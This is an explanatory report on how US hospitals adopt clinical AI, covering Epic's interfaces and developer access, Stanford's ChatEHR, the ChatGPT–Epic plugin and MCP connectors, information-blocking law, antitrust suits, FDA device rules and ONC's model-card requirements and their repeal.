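Customers of Epic, the leading vendor, were more likely than other hospitals to have a third-party model. About 46% of them had one (51% of the 90% with any models), compared with 27% of other hospitals (54% of the 50% with any models). Among hospitals with any models, Epic's customers were only three points less likely to have a third-party one, and the gap should be much larger if Epic were shutting out other developers. Epic's customers were also much more likely to have built their own models.

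Third-party sourcing fell from 59% to 52% between 2023 and 2024, but most of the fall was among hospitals with other EHRs, where it dropped from 69% to 54%. Among the leading vendor's customers it went from 53% to 51%, which does not suggest that the vendor is shutting out third parties. The rise in "don't know" answers could account for some of the overall decline.

Hospitals can do without their EHR vendor's models. Among for-profit hospitals with predictive models, only 25% had any from their EHR vendor, while 79% had some from a third party. A few large chains may have made the decision to use other suppliers for many of these hospitals, and a small independent hospital could not easily copy them.

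So the 2024 figures are better evidence of convenience than of lock-in, though the vendor creates part of that convenience. Half of the executives in Redesign Health's survey cited the difficulty of deploying outside products, and Epic influences that difficulty through the interfaces it offers. In October 2026, Epic reduced it with a feature that links its AI tools to outside apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

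The figures also predate AI Charting. In Redesign Health's survey, 80% of executives expected to give Epic's products even more priority over the next three to five years. If hospitals cancel outside contracts on a large scale and Epic then raises its prices, hospitals that chose its products for convenience could find themselves locked in. The federal survey would be slow to show the shift away from outside models, because a hospital that replaced nine of its ten would still report that it used third-party models.

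### Where outside tools still win

Executives in the same survey rated how well outside suppliers could compete with Epic in 17 areas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Imaging scored highest at 3.52, followed by discharge planning and quality reporting at 3.51 each. Bed management, clinical decision support and the exchange of data between systems were near the bottom. The lowest score was 3.16, only about a third of a point below the highest, so the exact order means little. Two of the top three areas do extend beyond the EHR, however. Scans are mostly stored outside it, and discharge planning involves nursing homes and other organisations that may not use Epic.

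When asked where a new startup had the best chance, 48% of the executives chose tools for clinicians, such as note-taking, 44% chose imaging, and only 4% chose data exchange. 64% also said they were likely to buy from a startup with three or fewer customers, which is hard to reconcile with 71% being "Epic-first". A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to a purchase, so the share who would actually sign such a contract is surely lower.

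Actual use is a better guide than stated preference. In the federal survey, 73% of hospitals that relied only on third-party or home-built models used them for billing, compared with 58% of those that had models from their EHR vendor. For treatment recommendations, the figures were 16% and 53%. Outside suppliers seem to do better in administration than in decisions made inside the record. Outpatient practices also say they prefer a single software suite, but Pennic (2026), in *KLAS*, reports that 57% rely on third-party tools for note-taking.

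At least one large hospital group has expanded its use of an outside note-taking tool since Epic launched a rival. BJC Health and WashU Medicine in St Louis gave Abridge to 450 clinicians in 2025 and evaluated its effect on documentation time and on the experience of doctors and patients. By September 2026, about 4,000 clinicians could use it. This account comes from an announcement by Abridge (2026), which had a commercial interest in publicising the expansion. Two months later, *What Epic still can't replace* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology leaders at HealthPartners, Penn Medicine and Seattle Children's still preferred outside tools to Epic's in some areas.

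## How outside developers, chatbots and agents get access to the record

A hospital that prefers an outside tool to its EHR vendor's own still has to give that tool access to the record. The tool needs an identity that the EHR recognises, the hospital's approval, and permission for each type of data. Permission to read a patient's medications does not include permission to change them.

### Registration, approval and permissions

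A developer must register a tool on Epic's website before connecting it to Epic. The website issues two client IDs, which work like usernames for software, one for test systems and one for live records. The registration also lists the interfaces the tool will use, such as those for laboratory results and medications. According to Epic, the developer cannot edit the registration after marking the tool ready for live use. A developer who later wants to add the allergies interface, for example, has to register the tool again.

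The hospital then signs an agreement with Epic, which it needs to do only once for all tools of this kind. An employee with the right security permission looks up the client ID and "downloads" the tool. This copies the registration into the hospital's EHR so that its server will accept the tool's requests. Epic asks developers to encrypt stored data, record who used it and avoid overloading the hospital's systems. It does not verify the safety or performance of their software, so the hospital has to do so itself.

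A tool that a clinician opens can use the clinician's login, which restricts it to the data that clinician may see. A model that checks every inpatient overnight has no user to log in, so it authenticates with a secret or a cryptographic key. Epic recommends a different secret for each hospital, which limits the damage if somebody steals one.

SMART on FHIR, the standard for starting apps inside the EHR, expresses permissions as "scopes", each of which combines a type of data with the actions allowed on it. For example, the scope "user/Observation.rs" lets a tool read and search the laboratory results and vital signs available to its user. Adding an observation requires the letter "c", for create. But a write scope is useful only if the EHR has an interface that accepts the data, and the version of OpenEMR described earlier had none for clinical data.

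### Required interfaces and optional ones

Under a federal rule from 2020, a vendor that wants government certification for its EHR must offer a FHIR interface for reading a standard set of data, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. The vendor must publish the interface's technical documentation. It may charge hospitals for installing and running the interface, but it may charge outside developers only for extra services. The rule did not require vendors to let outside tools place orders or file notes.

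ASTP/ONC's *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a presentation from the US health department's technology office, reports that the share of hospitals with FHIR-based interfaces rose from 84% in 2019 to 93% in 2024. The figures cover interfaces meant to give patients access to their records, so they do not show how many hospitals have connected an outside AI tool.

Epic offers more than the required minimum. It publishes specifications for over 800 free interfaces on its open.epic website and sells further access and support through a programme called Vendor Services. Epic's *Developer Support* compares the two.

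| | open.epic | Vendor Services |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Companies that meet Epic's enrolment criteria |
| Annual fee | None | $1,900 |
| Standard and public interfaces | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for private interfaces and for Clarity, Epic's reporting database | No | Yes |
| Help from Epic's staff | General guidance | Technical support, at an hourly rate |
| Testing | Shared test system | Test systems with adjustable data, on request |

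The annual fee is small for a company selling to hospitals, though the hourly charges could add up. The split between free and paid interfaces matters more. A tool that only summarises recent notes may need only the free ones, but a developer who wants to train a risk model on years of records from Clarity, or needs a function that only a private interface offers, must enrol on Epic's terms.

### ChatEHR, Stanford's own chatbot

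In January 2024, Stanford Health Care gave its staff a secure website for using language models with patient data. Staff had to copy text into it from the record, which discouraged them from using it for long histories. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, ChatEHR, which fetches the record automatically.

A clinician opens a ChatEHR tab inside Epic, chooses which types of data to include and how far back to go, and types a question. The software collects the data and places it in the model's context window, the text the model can process at one time. If the record is too long, the software splits it and handles the parts in parallel. Most of the data arrives through FHIR, but some, such as referral records and organ transplant details, comes in other formats.

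Most answers take less than 20 seconds. Answers for large records can take up to 50 seconds. Fetching the record accounts for at least two-thirds of that time, so a faster language model would not help much.

Stanford tested its chatbot, ChatEHR, with 15 users in January 2025 and about 150 by June. In September it opened the chatbot to some 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who had to watch a training video first. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions, and about 100 used the chatbot on a given day. By July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the chatbot had more than 3,400 active users and had passed 150,000 sessions.

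The chat window accounts for 40% of ChatEHR's use. The rest comes from programs that run fixed prompts on groups of patients. One program identifies surgical patients who might benefit from having an internal-medicine doctor share their care. The eligibility criteria for this service are specific to Stanford.

Shah and colleagues also measured errors, which few hospitals have done for a language model in daily use. They split 719 summaries from the first three months into separate claims and checked each claim against the patient's record. The average summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. Common errors in the pilot included wrong sequences of events and confused laboratory values. Shah told Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient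 records*, that nobody knows whether these rates are high or low. It would be useful to compare them with the error rate in summaries that doctors write under the same time pressure.

The language models cost Stanford about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 per question, far less than the staff. Three full-time employees from an IT department of 900 built the prototype in about four months, spent another three or four months on the pilot and now maintain the system. Clinicians and students also contributed.

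The team estimates that ChatEHR saves $6 million in its first year. Trang reports that most of this is extra revenue from finding patients who could move to less intensive facilities, which frees beds sooner. The estimate for the chat window is weaker because Shah and colleagues assumed that each question saves ten minutes and did not measure this. At that rate, 100 people each asking three questions would save 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year.

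Shah, who also co-founded a health-data startup, builds in-house mainly because Stanford already runs about 1,500 IT systems, and each new supplier brings its own logins, updates and product plans. Other research hospitals have made the same choice. Penn Medicine was testing a similar tool with around 70 clinicians in January 2026. Duke's Scout, described in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), links every claim in an answer to its source in the record, which makes errors easier to catch.

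Ashley Beecy, the chief AI officer at Sutter Health in California, told Trang that building such a tool takes a lot of engineering and constant maintenance. Beecy expected EHR vendors to make it a standard feature. Epic said in January that its clinician assistant, Art, would be able to hold conversations within a few months. Shah said Stanford would not build its own tools if Epic's were good enough and cost nothing extra, but doubted that Epic would build tools for tasks like the surgical screening. For such tasks, Epic offers Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own automations on Epic's software.

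### ChatGPT's read-only connection

Hospitals without a team like Stanford's can connect a commercial chatbot instead. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a link between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for healthcare organisations. UCSF Health in San Francisco was piloting the link at the time, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Integrates ChatGPT With Epic EHRs* (2026). Clinicians can use it in ChatGPT, and Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that they can also use it inside some Epic screens.

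The set-up in OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* follows the general process above:

1. The hospital gets two client IDs from OpenAI, one for testing and one for live records.
2. The hospital's Epic team uses the test ID to request the app. OpenAI approves the request, and the team downloads the app, switches it on and confirms which FHIR interfaces it may use.
3. A ChatGPT administrator at the hospital creates a plugin, enters the web address of the hospital's FHIR test server and chooses which staff roles can use the plugin.
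4. Test users sign in with Epic test accounts and try the connection on made-up patients.
5. The hospital repeats the process with the live ID and the live server's address.
6. Each clinician signs in to Epic through the plugin with their own account.

A clinician can then ask, for example, what has changed since a patient's last visit. The request succeeds only if the hospital has approved the relevant interface, the clinician's role has access to the plugin and the clinician's Epic account allows access to that patient's chart. Settings in ChatGPT cannot override a restriction in Epic.

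The connection cannot update the record, place an order or message a patient. This prevents some serious errors, such as a chatbot ordering the wrong drug, but a clinician could still act on a wrong summary. The hospital also needs a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires before an outside company handles a hospital's patient data on its behalf. OpenAI warns that a working plugin does not mean the agreement covers every use.

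ChatGPT reads only the FHIR data that the hospital has approved. At Stanford, it would probably miss the referral and transplant information that ChatEHR gets in other formats. But a hospital can set up ChatGPT without writing any software.

### MCP and Epic's Connectors

A developer who connects a chatbot to five systems may have to write five separate connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format meant to reduce that work. A program called an MCP server gives the language model a list of "tools", each with a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might return laboratory results for a given patient and range of dates. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the request and returns the answer. A model that uses tools to work through a task, choosing each step itself, is usually called an agent.

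*EHR-MCP* describes a 2025 test at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. Researchers wrote MCP tools for the hospital's database and gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, six tasks from the infection control team's work. The model consistently chose and ran the right tools, but the test covered only eight patients. The researchers had also designed the tools for this kind of work, so an agent with a long list of general tools might do worse.

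Epic introduced Connectors in October 2026. Landi reports that they let Epic's own agents (Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing) look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' apps. Agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory can use Connectors too. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's app marketplace from March 2027.

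Connectors are outgoing, meaning that Epic's agent calls the outside app. The clinician talks to Art, and the outside company supplies a function in the background. At a conference in November 2026, Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, said that Epic would also build incoming MCP connections on the same timetable. These would let an outside company's agent call Epic. This matters commercially because clinicians could then work in the outside company's product and might rarely need Art.

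Papajani did not say which functions the incoming connections would include. Brendan Keeler, who works on data exchange at the consultancy HTD Health, told the same session that "MCP is just an API" and would have the same limits as the interfaces beneath it. For example, an agent preparing a patient's discharge needs to read the notes, order drugs to take home and book a follow-up appointment. If the EHR has no interface for booking, the agent cannot book the appointment through an MCP server, however capable its model is.

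Developers sometimes get round a missing interface with software that logs in, reads the screen and clicks buttons as a member of staff would. Keeler pointed out that this can reach parts of the work that an interface does not. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, accepted that such software has its uses but argued that a direct connection is faster and cheaper to run. Screen-operating software needs a virtual computer for each session, and a redesigned screen can break it.

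Howard is probably right where a suitable interface exists, and Keeler's point concerns the cases where none does. Support for MCP alone does not guarantee that an agent can do the work, so a hospital considering one should ask the supplier to list each step of the task and the interface the agent would use for it.

### Developers' complaints and Epic's reply

STAT, a health news outlet, has reported complaints from outside developers and hospitals that they struggled to get access or help from Epic. When a STAT reporter raised the complaints at the November session, Howard replied that Epic supplies the technology, while patients and health systems decide which applications connect. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," Howard said. Papajani added that developers can use open.epic without Epic's approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to address without details.

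Keeler acknowledged that Epic had improved its support programme, but said some developers still worry about the intellectual property terms in its contract. Their concern is understandable, because Epic also sells products that compete with theirs, and a startup that asks Epic's engineers for help may have to explain how its product works.

Epic's reply is accurate for the free interfaces. A hospital can approve a registered tool that uses them, and Epic does not judge the tool's quality. But hospitals can choose only among tools that work with the interfaces Epic has built, and Epic decides which functions to offer and which to reserve for Vendor Services. Epic's terms describe the open.epic interfaces as a subset of its technology. So patients and hospitals choose the applications, but Epic strongly influences what those applications can do.

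### The information-blocking rules

A vendor or hospital that refuses access may be breaking federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which is any practice likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires it or an exception applies. The rules took effect in April 2021 and apply to healthcare providers, developers of certified health software, and the networks and exchanges that pass records between organisations. They therefore cover Epic and its customers but generally not a company that only makes an AI tool, though such a company can complain if a covered organisation blocks it.

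The law is stricter for vendors and networks than for hospitals. They break it if they know, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access. A hospital breaks it only if it also knows that the practice is unreasonable.

The main exceptions cover most of the ordinary reasons for refusing or delaying a request:

- **Harm, privacy and security.** A hospital can refuse a tool that lacks a legally required patient consent or fails its security policy, provided it applies the policy consistently.
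- **Infeasibility and maintenance.** A vendor need not do something it cannot do, for example during a disaster, and can take systems offline for repairs.
- **Manner.** If the two sides cannot agree on how to deliver the data, or the vendor cannot technically do what the developer asked, the vendor can supply the data in another way.
- **Fees and licensing.** A vendor can charge reasonable fees, including a profit, and license its technology. It may not set the fee according to whether the developer is a competitor.

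A developer has a fairly clear complaint if a vendor charges it more than other developers because its product competes with the vendor's. It has a harder case if its agent needs a function the vendor never built, since the vendor may be able to offer the same data in another form.

The health department's inspector general can fine vendors and networks that block information up to $1 million per violation. Under a 2024 rule, a hospital found to have blocked information instead loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare rates. The government can also withdraw certification from a vendor's product, which would be a severe penalty because hospitals need certified software to avoid other payment cuts.

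Enforcement was slow to start. The inspector general could not fine vendors until September 2023, and when the department promised a crackdown two years later, it had still not publicly announced a fine against any of them. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the share of exchanges that had experienced possible blocking fell from over 90% in 2019 to 71% in 2025. These are the exchanges' own judgements, and many of the incidents may have fallen within an exception.

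The Cures Act does not let companies sue directly for information blocking, but its rules can support a claim under other laws. PointClickCare, which sells record software to nursing homes, had used picture puzzles to stop Real Time Medical Systems' automated programs from collecting patient data. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the practice. The court found that Real Time would probably win a claim of unfair competition under Maryland law, because PointClickCare's conduct appeared to be information blocking. The ruling is encouraging for developers of screen-operating software, but it concerned a preliminary order, and Real Time was collecting the data for nursing homes that wanted it to have access.

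### Lawsuits over access to Epic records

Particle Health, a startup whose platform lets insurers retrieve and analyse patient records, has brought the most advanced antitrust case over access to Epic's records. It sued Epic in a New York federal court in September 2024, accusing the company of using its power over health records to take over the market for such "payer platforms" (Particle Health, 2024).

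In September 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald allowed part of Particle's case against Epic to proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025), the surviving claims include monopolisation, attempted monopolisation, interference with contracts, and monopoly leveraging, which is the use of power in one market to gain an advantage in another. PYMNTS reports that the judge dismissed Particle's defamation claim and some of its other antitrust claims. The ruling does not establish that Epic did what Particle alleges, because a judge at this stage assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

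Much of Particle Health's antitrust case against Epic now depends on whether payer platforms are a separate market from EHR software. If they are just one feature of that software, Epic can hardly have extended its power from one market into another. Keeler called market definition "the whole ballgame (for now)" in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. The judge limited the first round of evidence to questions relevant to market definition, such as what each company's product does. Within two weeks, the companies were accusing each other of misreading her order, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*.

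The case concerns insurers rather than clinical AI. But a developer of note-taking tools could make a similar argument if Epic used its control of the record to favour AI Charting. The developer would face the same difficulty in showing that such tools are a separate market.

CureIS, a company that works with managed-care insurers, filed a similar federal case in 2025, according to Exponent's *epic systems faces antitrust lawsuit* (2025). In a suit filed that December, the Texas attorney general added the accusation that Epic restricts parents' access to their children's records, according to Landi's *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* (2025).

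Epic has also gone to court over access it considers too loose. In early 2026 it sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to national record-sharing networks, and several companies that had obtained records through those networks. One of them, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in March that it had requested records as if for treatment and passed them to law firms (Aguilar, Trang and Palmer, 2026, *Epic notches a legal win, but the saga continues*). GuardDog agreed never to use the networks again, subject to a judge's approval. The admission supports Epic's argument that networks need to check who is asking for records and why.

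In the same case, Epic had accused another company, SelfRx, of taking more than 100,000 records for financial gain, but it dropped those claims in June (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. In three class actions filed in March, patients accuse Epic of improperly disclosing the same records that it is suing others for obtaining.

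## US rules: medical-device law and certification of record software

A developer whose tool can read the record may still need a federal agency's permission to sell it for clinical use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies record software, and its rules require vendors to offer a FHIR interface. Whether FDA's rules apply depends mainly on what the tool is for, while ONC's apply mainly according to who supplies it. A sepsis model can therefore fall under both sets of rules, one of them or neither.

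### Four conditions for software that is not a device

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease can be a device. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, the same law that prohibits information blocking. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the act exempts some decision-support software. The law firm Frier Levitt stresses that the software must meet all four of these conditions:

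1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
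4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets these conditions. The guidance does not bind companies or courts, but a company that ignores it risks a dispute with FDA. The 2022 version was strict. It treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, recommended one course of action instead of several options, or supported an urgent decision. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added restrictions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

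On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced that version with the current one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes similar leniency for certain prediction software. Under this approach, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, FDA still considers the product a device but does not intend to apply the device rules to it. A company that relies on this has less protection than one whose software meets all four conditions, because FDA can change its policy without a new law.

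FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. They also consider it unusual that FDA made such substantial changes without first seeking public comment.

### A chest X-ray detector, a sepsis alert and a note summariser

The chest X-ray detector analyses a medical image, so it fails the first condition and is a device, even if it explains its findings well.

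A sepsis alert is harder to classify. Most sepsis models use laboratory results, diagnoses and charted vital signs, which are ordinary medical information. A model that analysed the continuous trace from a heart monitor would not meet the first condition. The boundary is unclear because the 2022 guidance counted some repeated measurements, such as continuous glucose monitor readings, as a "pattern". A model that reassesses vital signs every 15 minutes is fairly close to that.

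The fourth condition is the larger obstacle. A nurse who has to respond within minutes has little time to examine why the software raised an alert. The 2022 guidance listed, as an example of a device, an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. FDA's leniency towards some predictions weakens the objection to risk scores, but new guidance cannot remove the fourth condition, because it is in the statute. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action is probably still a device. A weekly list of outpatients who may need follow-up has a better claim to exemption, since staff have time to check the reasons for each name.

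Practice has not always matched this reading of the law. Epic's original sepsis model went into wide use without FDA clearance. Prenosis, a smaller company, sought FDA authorization for its Sepsis ImmunoScore and received it in April 2024.

A note summariser may qualify for a different exemption. The Cures Act also excludes electronic records that serve the same purpose as a paper chart, provided they are part of ONC-certified software and do not interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment. ONC certification can therefore affect whether software falls under FDA's rules. But a language model does more than display a chart, because it chooses which facts to include. If it also suggests a diagnosis, that is a recommendation, and the software must meet the four conditions to be exempt.

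Linking each statement to its source, as Duke's Scout does, would help a summariser meet the fourth condition. Clinicians need to be able to check the text, because summaries can contain unsupported claims, as Stanford's did. FDA's guidance does not specify how much checking a clinician must realistically be able to do when the summary covers hundreds of pages.

| Condition | Chest X-ray detector | Sepsis alert | Note summariser |
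|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails | Met if it uses ordinary record entries | Met if it reads only text |
| Medical information | Irrelevant after the first failure | Met | Met |
| Support for a professional | Irrelevant | FDA's policy on risk scores has softened | Met if it serves clinicians |
| Basis open to review | Irrelevant | Doubtful when the alert is urgent | Easier to meet with links to sources |
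| Likely status | Device | Probably a device | Probably not a device if it only summarises |

### 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification

The maker of a software device usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. The most common route is a 510(k), named after a section of the device law. The maker compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. It must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences neither make the new device less safe or effective nor raise new kinds of safety questions.

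A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification. FDA then assesses the evidence for the device itself and, if it grants the request, creates a new category with requirements for every device in it. Later makers can use the first device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding and is rare for the kinds of tools described here.

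In 2018, FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for stroke software that checks CT scans for signs of a blocked brain artery and notifies a specialist. The decision created a category for triage software, which has since allowed other companies to obtain 510(k) clearance for similar products, including some that flag a suspected pneumothorax on a chest X-ray. Prenosis also used the De Novo route for its sepsis tool.

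The FDA authorizes software for a specific use. Under the rules for the triage category, software may notify staff about an urgent scan but may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue. The chest X-ray tool at the Royal Surrey in England outlines possible abnormalities, and a US maker would need a different clearance for that function. A hospital should therefore check that the cleared use matches its plans before it configures the PACS and RIS.

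Clearance is also limited evidence that a tool will help a hospital's patients. Makers of imaging software commonly test it on past scans, and a 510(k) does not generally require proof that patients fare better. FDA does not check the tool on each buyer's scanners or patients, so a hospital still needs a silent trial. Mondaq reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on the same day it revised its decision-support guidance. Makers now have less official advice on what evidence to collect.

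### Changing a model under an agreed plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine learning, because retraining a model on new data can alter its results for many patients at once. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with their application. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another application.

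FDA's guidance recommends that a plan for changing AI software have three parts. The first describes each proposed change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, suppose the maker of a pneumothorax detector expects hospitals to buy a new brand of X-ray machine, and its plan allows retraining on images from that brand. Before release, the new version must detect at least 90% of pneumothoraces and correctly clear at least 85% of other X-rays, in a test set of 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 800 without. The retrained model detects 188 of the 200 (94%) but wrongly flags 136 of the 800, so it correctly clears only 83%. The maker therefore cannot release it under the plan.

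The plan also cannot cover a change in intended use, so the maker would need a new application if it wanted the detector to look for lung cancer as well. Retraining at individual hospitals is possible in principle, but the plan must describe it. If FDA required clearance for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, this condition would matter because hospitals can train that model on their own patients.

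A predetermined change control plan saves the manufacturer time, but it also means that a hospital's model may change without a new FDA decision. An update that meets the plan's targets on the manufacturer's test set could still perform worse on one hospital's patients. Hospitals can ask to see the permitted changes before they buy, and their contracts can require notice of each update.

### Models that a hospital builds for itself

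The definition of a device has no general exception for software that a hospital writes. A sepsis alert has the same intended use whether Epic or the hospital's own data scientists built it. In practice, FDA has concentrated on products that companies sell. Its regulations also exempt doctors and other licensed practitioners from registration and the 510(k) process if they make a device solely for use in their own practice. It is unsettled whether a hospital with thousands of staff can rely on an exemption for individual practitioners.

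The closest precedent for models that hospital staff build and run is the regulation of tests that hospital laboratories develop for their own use. In 2024, FDA issued a rule that treated these tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, reasoning that a laboratory provides a professional service and does not sell a product. A hospital could make the same argument about its own models. But the court also relied on a separate federal law that governs laboratories, and no equivalent law covers hospital software.

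The uncertainty affects the many US hospitals that have built their own models. A hospital's legal position is weaker if it sells its model or supplies it to other hospitals, because it then acts much more like a manufacturer. For a model that stays in one hospital, the four conditions are still a sensible guide. A home-built list for scheduling follow-up calls carries little legal risk, but an alert that prompts emergency treatment carries more.

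Even at their strictest, ONC's rules did not fill this gap, because they applied to vendors of certified software. A hospital that connected its own model to its record software did not become such a vendor.

### HTI-1 and the 31 source attributes

Certification is voluntary for vendors, but few could sell to US hospitals without it. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC used this influence in its HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

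From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) calls these "source attributes", and many people call the set a model card. They included the tool's developer and funding, its intended patients, its training data, its accuracy and the arrangements for monitoring it. A hospital considering a sepsis model could learn, for example, whether the model used antibiotics as an input, as Epic's original model did.

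HTI-1 covered more software than FDA's device rules. Its definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), covered any decision-support technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A readmission score could qualify even if FDA had never reviewed it. Language models would probably qualify too when a certified vendor supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

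ONC required an EHR vendor to provide the information for another company's tool if the vendor supplied that tool as part of a certified product. The vendor had no such duty for a tool the hospital bought separately, even when the tool used the vendor's data and displayed its output in the record. A hospital could therefore get a model card for Epic's sepsis model but have no right to one for a rival product it had bought directly. The rule would normally not cover a chest X-ray detector connected to the PACS either.

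HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum level of accuracy. For some attributes, including external validation, a vendor could state that no information was available. That was still useful, because a hospital could see that nobody had tested the model elsewhere. Vendors also had to analyse and reduce risks such as inaccuracy, unfairness and poor security, and publish a summary of how they did so.

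### Why ONC dropped the model cards

In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their hospital's leaders and EHR vendor to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would abolish the source-attribute requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, including the one for decision support.

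The California Department of Justice (2026) summarised ONC's four reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical knowledge to use the cards, and it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It had also found no evidence of the expected benefits. Vendors of certified software complained that other technology companies did not face the same duties. ONC also expected innovation to increase if vendors had less paperwork.

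California replied in a letter that hospitals do need the information. Its attorney general began an inquiry into hospital algorithms in 2022. Many of the hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased, and hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. California argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

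Neither side had good evidence about how often hospitals used the cards. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to publish a study. California's inquiry started before the cards existed, so it supports the need for information but not the value of this format. The coalition's respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, so they were likely to favour transparency.

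California's strongest example concerns an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A careful buyer could have spotted the problem from a card that described the output as predicted cost, but only by recognising that cost can understate need.

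Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments on the model cards opposed their removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee tools, not bedside clinicians. This is a good answer to ONC's first argument, because a doctor does not need to study a model's training data during a consultation if a competent committee has already done so.

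### What HTI-5 changed

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The rule removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The changes to decision support went ahead despite the objections. Vendors no longer have to display or update source attributes for predictive tools, or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required. The rule left information blocking unchanged.

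GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December 2026 as the rule's general effective date and 1 January 2027 as the effective date for three amendments. Nonalgorithmic reports that the model-card requirements end on 28 December 2026.

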